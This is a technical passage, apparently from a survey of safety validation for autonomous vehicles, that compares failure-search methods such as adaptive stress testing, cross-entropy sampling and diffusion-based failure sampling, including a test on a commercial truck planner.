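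Simple fault rules can hide needless braking. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, never blames a stationary car for a collision, following the earlier benchmark nuPlan. It blames a car hit from behind only if that car was changing lane. A car that stayed in its lane, braked hard for a shadow on a motorway and was hit from behind would therefore not be blamed.

How much this matters depends on the simulator. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving planners, examined 200 vehicle collisions for which the tested car was not at fault. 98% were rear-end collisions, and 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. The other vehicles were replaying recorded movements and could not react. When the testbed let them react, the rate of not-at-fault collisions fell by 28 percentage points, while the rate of at-fault collisions hardly changed. Most of the 200 were therefore probably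 caused by the replay, and a filter that drops not-at-fault collisions would be right to remove them. But it would also remove the dozen or so that followed hard braking, which might reveal a real defect.

### Judging a search by its own reward

The RSS experiment also shows how an evaluation can hide a narrowing in the range of failures found. Its main result is the distribution of $f_{\text{imp}}$, which the reward also uses. A higher $f_{\text{imp}}$ shows that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for, but not whether the collisions came from many faults or from one. A thousand sequences drawn from a single trained agent could easily be variants of one crash.

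In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) measured diversity one way to guide the search and another way to evaluate it. Their search favoured tests whose settings, such as the starting position or the layout of parked cars, differed from those of tests already chosen. They then ran the tests and grouped the failures by what the system did, so a search could not score well merely by varying irrelevant settings.

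On the parking task, a search aimed only at likely failures found a median of 14.5 failures per run, but only 5 distinct ones. Adding diversity as a second objective lowered the total to 10 and raised the number of distinct failures to 7, so comparing totals alone would favor the narrower search.

A walking humanoid robot showed no benefit, as both searches found a single distinct failure. For a self-driving car, the median rose from 3 to 5.5, but results varied widely between runs. Choosing the tests most likely to fail also did slightly better for the car than choosing tests that balanced likelihood with diversity.

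Researchers who group failures must choose the number of groups, and that choice affects which method performs best. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. Their method covered the most groups in almost every case, which is more convincing than a lead at one chosen number.

### Keeping a set of trade-offs

Bartlett and colleagues used *multi-objective search*, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives at once, rather than combining the objectives into one score. The options it keeps form the *Pareto front*. In the running example, failures B to E are all on the front for probability and loss, including D, which no weighted sum of log-probability and loss could return.

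*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to driving. Its system, SAGE, changes the path of one vehicle in a recorded traffic scene to make that vehicle collide with the tested car. The two objectives are aggression and realism, and staying within the road layout is a separate requirement.

Nie and colleagues train two versions of the same motion model, one that mostly favours aggression and one that mostly favours realism. They then average the two networks' weights in a proportion the tester chooses, so the tester can adjust the balance between aggression and realism without retraining. The table compares three settings with CAT, an earlier generator. A higher penalty means less realistic behaviour.

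| Generator | Success against a replayed car | Success against a learned driver | Behaviour penalty (replayed car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 |
| SAGE, all weight on aggression | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 |
| SAGE, equal weights | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, all weight on realism | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 |

SAGE gives up some successful attacks for much more realistic behaviour. At its most aggressive, it comes close to CAT against the learned driver, which is the more informative test because the replayed car follows its recorded path and cannot react.

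None of these figures measures the range of failures found. Adjusting the other vehicle's aggressiveness may produce a milder or harsher version of the same cut-in. Nie and colleagues show examples of varied manoeuvres but do not count failure modes.

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) can identify exactly what a search missed, though they did not test driving models. They tested models that classify images, detect paraphrases and write code, corrupting the inputs in four ways at six levels each. That gives only 1,296 combinations, so they ran them all and worked out the true Pareto front between damage to performance and fidelity to the original input. The front contained between 12 and 30 combinations.

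They scored each search by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the whole search. These are the ranges over eight comparisons:

| What the search looked for | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage and fidelity as separate objectives (TESTNAV) | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Fidelity only | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| The smaller of the two, with a genetic algorithm | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| The smaller of the two, with greedy search | 0.46 to 0.78 |
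| Nothing (random order) | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Damage only | 0.19 to 0.38 |

Searching for damage alone did worse than picking combinations at random, which is strong evidence of narrowing. Arif and colleagues conclude that both objectives are necessary, but their figures only partly support this. The fidelity-only search came within 0.085 of TESTNAV, and its best score was higher than any of TESTNAV's, so it must have won at least one comparison. The searches that used a single combined score won five of their eight comparisons.

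A Pareto front can also omit a failure mode. Suppose the running example had another failure, a side impact with a probability of 0.0003 and a loss of 90. D is both more probable and more harmful, so the side impact would not be on the front, even if a different fault in the truck's software caused it.

*Quality-diversity search* avoids this by keeping the best failure of each kind. The tester sorts failures into a grid, for example by direction of impact and the manoeuvre before it, and compares each failure only with others in the same cell. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a five-by-five grid to attack models that grade the reasoning of language models. The paper notes that even a full grid covers only the kinds of attack it describes. Likewise, a driving grid with no entry for roadworks would not cover them.

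### When a narrow search is the right one

Testers often narrow the search deliberately. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a collision is valid evidence against a driving system only if it is attributable to that system. A team that has just repaired a braking fault also has good reason to search only for braking failures.

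Rewarding a narrower set of failures can also make testing more efficient. Dynasto's learning agent, which earns its bonus only for valid crashes, found more valid failures in the same number of tests than the older agent rewarded for any crash, though not necessarily a wider variety of them.

Designing a reward to narrow the search depends on the tester knowing which failures matter. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) states that scores engineers write by hand can direct a search to areas where failures are likely, such as the limits of the input range, but that these scores are biased and sometimes concentrate the search where there are no failures. A narrow search is therefore easiest to justify for known faults and hardest to justify early in development, when the aim is to discover unknown ones.

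If the budget allows, testers can label crashes instead of discarding them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly beforehand, the car had 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop (about 32 metres at 20 metres per second). This rule is generous in calling crashes avoidable, because it ignores reaction time and whether the danger was visible yet. But a reader who disagrees with it can apply a different rule to the same crashes, which would be impossible if a filter in the reward had kept the search from finding them.

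### Finding out what a search has missed

The number of failures a search finds is poor evidence of how varied they are. For one of the Dynasto drivers, choosing the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than choosing them at random. Across both drivers, it found only about 10% more groups of failures, and that difference was not statistically significant.

A tester can check this directly by planting a fault, such as making the car ignore vehicles beside it, and seeing whether the search finds the resulting side impacts. If a search guided by a headway score never finds them, side impacts are outside its scope.

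Repeating the search is easier to arrange. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that dangerous scenarios may form several separate regions, and that a tester who misses a whole region can no longer claim to have covered them all. It suggests rerunning the optimiser from different starting points or with different step lengths. That helps when the optimiser keeps finding the same failures, but not when the reward ignores a kind of danger, so some runs should use a different reward.

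The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both have missed. Suppose one search finds 12 failure modes and another finds 10, with 8 found by both. If the searches were independent and all modes equally easy to find, the estimated total would be $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$. Together they found 14, so about one would be missing. If the two searches tend to miss the same modes, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low.

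Nie and colleagues trained drivers against different scenario generators and tested each driver on the others' scenarios. A driver trained with CAT crashed in 30% of CAT's scenarios but in 39% of those from a rule-based generator. Drivers trained on the rule-based scenarios crashed in only 29% of those same scenarios. The results vary by four or five percentage points between runs, but they suggest that CAT's scenarios leave out some situations that the rule-based ones contain.

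Real crashes are the most independent check, because no search reward selected them. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, build test scenarios from the US road-safety regulator's records of crashes involving automated vehicles. They note that a standard test for rear-end crashes varies only the speeds of the two cars and leaves out circumstances such as roadworks, which make failure much more likely.

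Their pipeline also narrows the records. Of 1,911 crashes with a usable description, they kept the 235 in which both parties were going straight or turning, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This excluded crashes while reversing, and 91% of the 235 took place at intersections. Where another driver's negligence had caused a rear-end crash, a language model replaced it with a plausible alternative.

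## Sampling many failures, and a comparison on a commercial truck planner

Most of the searches so far look for the best failure under some score, so variety has to come from a bonus, an extra objective or repeated runs. A tester can instead draw failures at random, in the proportions in which they would occur if disturbances followed the disturbance model. The target is then the *failure distribution*:

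$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

In the running example, most sampled failures would be light touches, but all four kinds of crash would eventually appear. A search for the most-likely or the worst-case failure is designed to find only one.

### A typical failure is not the likeliest one

If a sensor makes two independent errors at each of 50 timesteps, each normally distributed around zero, the most likely sequence has every error at zero. A random draw's log-density is 50 lower on average, and even the best of a thousand draws is about 31 lower. Real noise therefore almost never resembles the most likely sequence. Similarly, the most-likely failure tends to contain only the errors needed for the crash, while a randomly drawn failure has ordinary noise throughout.

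*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* points out that building the failure distribution serves all three standard tasks. Any sample from it is a failure, the most likely sample approximates the most likely failure, and the normalizing constant is the failure probability. This works well for the paper's runway detector, which has two input variables. Over long trajectories, the most likely sample can be far from the most likely failure.

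The failure distribution is also ideal for importance sampling, because every draw would fail and carry the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$, making the estimate exact. But as O'Kelly and colleagues note, a tester would already have to know $P_{\text{fail}}$, so practical methods approach the failure distribution in stages.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* starts with a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts its parameters until it produces many failures. In each round the tester

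1. draws a batch of disturbances from the current distribution and simulates them
2. sets a temporary threshold so that the most dangerous few per cent of the batch count as failures
3. weights each of these by $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, where $q$ is the distribution it came from
4. refits the distribution to the weighted examples.

The threshold tightens until it reaches the real definition of failure. (O'Kelly and colleagues' printed algorithm takes the minimum of the temporary and real thresholds, but their description requires the maximum. The minimum would skip the stages.)

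They applied the method to six vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80, with about 500 adjustable quantities. The method learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind that car drive 20% faster. For a driving policy that steers by camera, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous episodes as random simulation.

The method saves fewer simulations once those used for learning are counted. For a simpler driver, learning took 500,000 simulations, and another 100,000 then gave an estimated probability of 19.8 per million at the strictest threshold, with a standard error of 8.9. Using all 600,000 for random simulation would have given a standard error of about 4.5. For the camera-based driver, learning took only 20,000 simulations, and the method kept its advantage.

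A simple family of distributions can also miss failure modes. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low on average, roughly what one would expect from missing one of two equally likely modes. The paper's method, which chooses each disturbance according to the pendulum's current state, found both modes, and its estimate was only 4% too low.

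### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simple family with a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training gradually adds random noise to each example and teaches the network to remove it, so the network can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here each example is a whole sequence of disturbances, and the tester can request sequences with a particular level of robustness.

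Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the robustness of each.
2. Train the diffusion model on these pairs of disturbances and robustness.
3. Set a threshold that the least robust 30% to 50% of the batch fall below.
4. Ask the model for new disturbances with robustness between this threshold and the failure level, then simulate them to find their true robustness.
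5. Lower the threshold using the new batch, and add the batch to the stored data.
6. Retrain the model on the stored examples that fall below the threshold in use, and repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Asking for a specified robustness lets the model learn from near misses before it has many failures to train on. On a two-dimensional test problem, this cut the number of rounds needed from about eight to four.

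However, DiFS does not correct each example with the weight $p/q$, as the cross-entropy method does. It uses the disturbance model only to draw the first batch, so nothing later in the loop corrects the learned model if it drifts towards the wrong mix of failures. The tester has to check the mix against failures from random simulation, which are scarce for the systems that need DiFS.

### Tests against known failure distributions

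Delecki and colleagues made this check on five problems by running random simulations until they had about 1,000 true failures for each. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time. They gave DiFS 100,000 runs on the same problem, fewer than random simulation takes on average to find one failure.

*Coverage* is the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. A sampler that makes the pendulum fall only to the left can cover at most about half of the pendulum's failures. AST and the cross-entropy method both had coverage below 0.5 on the pendulum, the lander and the two-dimensional problem. DiFS had higher coverage than either on all five problems, and more than 66% of its samples were failures even on the lander and an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 disturbance values.

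The comparison is somewhat unfair to AST, which is designed to find one likely failure rather than reproduce the distribution. Low coverage doesn't show that AST performed badly at finding a likely failure.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the approach to driving with varying starting positions and speeds. A car crosses an intersection from the south while another car arrives from one of four directions, and the testers add errors to the first car's view of the second. They trained a separate model for each direction:

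| Other car comes from | Random failure rate | Diffusion failure rate | Cross-entropy failure rate | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The gain over random simulation ranges from about sixfold in the north to nearly 150,000-fold in the south. In the north, the cross-entropy method produced more failures per run but covered about half as much of the distribution. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that covers unusual failures has to sample disturbances that are less likely to cause a crash. A high failure rate can therefore mean that a method finds only a narrow range of failures.

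The sensor noise in this study is implausibly large. As printed, the position error has a standard deviation of about 2.6 units, while a lane is 0.04 units wide. Either this is a misprint or the car can barely sense where it is. The results still show how well each method matches a given distribution, but they don't indicate how real cars fail.

### The truck experiment

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, ran both AST and DiFS on a commercial planner. The planner samples long paths, chooses one using a hierarchy of rules, and refines it for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides. The researchers connected their tools without changing the planner's software.

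The test used the cut-in scene and the assumed bell-curve errors described earlier, with standard deviations in metres of

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the car along and across the road. Errors across the road are much smaller than errors along it. For a car 4 metres to the side, their standard deviation is only 0.225 metres.

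AST used the reward described earlier, with a penalty of $\alpha = 5{,}000$ for an episode without a collision and another 1,000 for each unit of the smallest distance between the vehicles. DiFS started with 500 random trajectories, kept the least robust 30%, and had one further batch of 500 for training. Both methods therefore trained on 1,000 episodes before the evaluation:

| Method | Episodes | Collisions | Mean log-probability | Mean severity |
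|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | none | none |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 164.75 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115.21 |

If speeds are in metres per second, the severities correspond to impact speeds of roughly 12.8 m/s for AST and 10.7 m/s for DiFS. The DiFS rate of 3.0% is nine collisions out of 300. That is a small count, but the 2,000 random runs make a random collision rate above about 0.15% unlikely, so DiFS probably found collisions at least 20 times as often as random sampling.

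AST cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for DiFS. Although AST is supposed to look for likely failures, its collisions were less likely than those DiFS found. They were also more severe and, according to Warner and colleagues, less varied.

### AST fell short on its own reward

The log-probabilities in the table are also the collisions' scores under AST's own reward, so the average DiFS collision scores 1,379 points higher than the average AST collision. The most likely collision must score at least as high as the best DiFS collision, so AST ended far from the optimum.

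This does not mean that AST should have behaved like DiFS, because 97% of DiFS episodes would have incurred the penalty. Suppose misses have the same log-probability as collisions, and ignore the distance term. The average totals are then

$$-2{,}870 - 0.054 \times 5{,}000 = -3{,}140 \quad \text{for AST}$$

and

$$-1{,}491 - 0.97 \times 5{,}000 = -6{,}341 \quad \text{for DiFS}.$$

AST's reliable but unlikely collisions have the better average. An agent that could repeat one of the more likely DiFS collisions every time would do even better, but AST did not find such a sequence.

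Warner and colleagues varied the penalty in short training runs of 300 episodes, with these results:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Collisions | Mean log-probability | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 | 126 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 | 152 |

The two larger penalties led to less likely collisions, as one would expect if the agent accepted less likely collisions in order to find them more reliably. The pattern is not smooth, though, and each row seems to be a single run. The less likely collisions were also more severe in every case. This may be because larger position errors delay the truck's braking, so it hits the car at a higher speed. The greater severity of the collisions AST found would then be a by-product of its large errors, since its reward contains no term for severity.

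Other settings mattered as much as the penalty. Increasing the memory of past episodes tenfold improved the mean log-probability from −5,360 to −3,182 while the collision rate stayed above 95%. When the learning rate was too high, only 3% of episodes ended in collisions, with a mean log-probability of −1,186 and a severity of 123, close to the figures for DiFS. An agent that has learned little adds fairly ordinary noise, so the few collisions it causes have higher probabilities.

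### The choice of learning algorithm

Warner and colleagues trained AST with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. At each step, the agent earns a bonus of $-\log \pi(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi$ is the probability density it gives to its own choice. If this bonus has a weight of 1 and there is no discounting, it combines with the AST reward as

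$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t)\Big] = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The agent then does best by staying close to the disturbance model while avoiding the penalty for a miss. As the penalty grows, the best possible agent draws from the failure distribution, if the disturbances are the only source of randomness. With these settings, AST and DiFS would have the same target, so the differences between their results would have to come from training.

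*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, gives a plausible reason for AST's trouble. It reports that the algorithm is particularly sensitive to the size of the rewards. When rewards are large, the agent learns quickly at first but then becomes nearly deterministic and gets stuck in a poor solution. A penalty of 5,000 is far larger than a bonus of a few points per step, so the agent may have settled on the first reliable collision it found.

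The training was also short. AST's collisions averaged −4,506 during training and −2,870 afterwards, which suggests that they were still becoming more likely when the simulation budget ran out. Some of the errors were also unnecessary. A collision requires the car to appear too far to the left, but the agent first pushed its perceived position to the right. Incomplete training seems to explain this better than the attempt to maximise log-probability, which is Warner and colleagues' explanation. The noise model is centred on zero, so an unnecessary push in either direction lowers the log-probability.

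### Mode collapse, and how well the truck data show it

Reinforcement learning can converge on one outcome even when others are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes this to the usual objective, the average reward. That average weights each outcome by how often the agent already produces it, so common outcomes receive larger updates.

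Suppose an agent causes one crash in 2% of episodes and an equally rewarded crash in 1%. Under Sinha and colleagues' idealised learning rule, by the time 97% of episodes end in one of the two crashes, the first is nearly 30 times as common as the second. They did not test AST, and soft actor-critic's bonus changes the objective, so the result does not apply directly. It applies more closely to the 2024 comparison, where AST used a standard algorithm that maximises average reward.

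For the truck, the evidence of collapse is mostly descriptive. Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, to 300 AST collisions. They then grouped the collisions into three clusters and turned the centre of each back into a sequence of sensor errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. An engineer can therefore investigate three error patterns instead of 300 recordings.

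The clusters do not fit well with the study's statement that all of AST's failures follow a single similar pattern. The sideways errors were much alike, but the errors along the road were less so, since the first three patterns explained only 40% of their variation. The number of clusters is also partly the analyst's choice, because K-means, the grouping method, requires it in advance. The study did not cluster the DiFS collisions, and nine collisions would hardly be enough to cluster. The evidence that DiFS finds more varied failures therefore comes much more from the earlier benchmarks than from the truck comparison.

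AST's noise also caused a collision in all 200 episodes when the cut-in distance changed by 5 metres in either direction. Warner and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure generalises, but AST could also have learned errors large enough to make the planner fail in almost any cut-in.

### What the log-probabilities leave out

The totals for AST and DiFS stop at the collision, so they depend on how long each episode lasted. With the car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, ordinary noise scores about −2 per timestep. A total of −1,491 could come from about 730 ordinary steps, and −2,870 from about 1,400. AST still did worse on its own reward, but part of the difference could reflect later collisions rather than less likely errors. Comparing each total with the average for ordinary noise over the same number of steps would separate these two effects.

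The noise model is meant as a cautious bound, but it treats errors at different timesteps as independent. A badly aligned sensor can be slightly wrong in the same direction for the whole episode. Under the model, such a run of errors is extremely unlikely, even though it may be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out. A proper bound would have to limit both the size and the duration of errors.

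### Were the nine DiFS collisions avoidable?

Warner and colleagues classified the nine collisions by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. They called a collision unavoidable if the required braking exceeded 7 m/s², the truck's maximum, and a planner failure otherwise. Four were unavoidable and five were planner failures. Ten other episodes were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

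The label "unavoidable" may cover crashes that the planner could have prevented by acting earlier. To avoid a car $d$ metres ahead that holds its speed, a truck closing at speed $v$ must brake at $v^2/(2d)$. At the average DiFS severity, this exceeds 7 m/s² once the gap falls below about 8 metres. In a straight rear-end crash at that speed, the required braking therefore exceeds the limit just before impact, however much room the truck had earlier.

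The timing supports this concern. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time-to-collision warning came 2.24 seconds before. Some of the four trucks might have stopped if they had braked at the warning. But the planner was acting on false positions, so some of the five planner failures might also have been hard to avoid. Replaying all nine with a different planner and the same errors would be a fairer test.

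### Severe failures are still rare in a perfect sample

Even a sampler that reproduced the failure distribution exactly would return mostly mild failures when those are the most common. In the running example, a tester who drew nine failures would have about a two in three chance of seeing neither the high-speed crash nor the pile-up.

A tester would need about 330 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pile-up. If 3% of runs produce a failure, as in the truck study, and each run takes about 47 seconds, collecting that many would take nearly six days of simulation on one machine, even with a perfect sampler.

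The tester can give severe failures more weight, as with the tilted distributions described earlier. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a danger score to shift a diffusion model's samples towards failures. But if that score measures only distance from failure, the tester still has to include severity in it.
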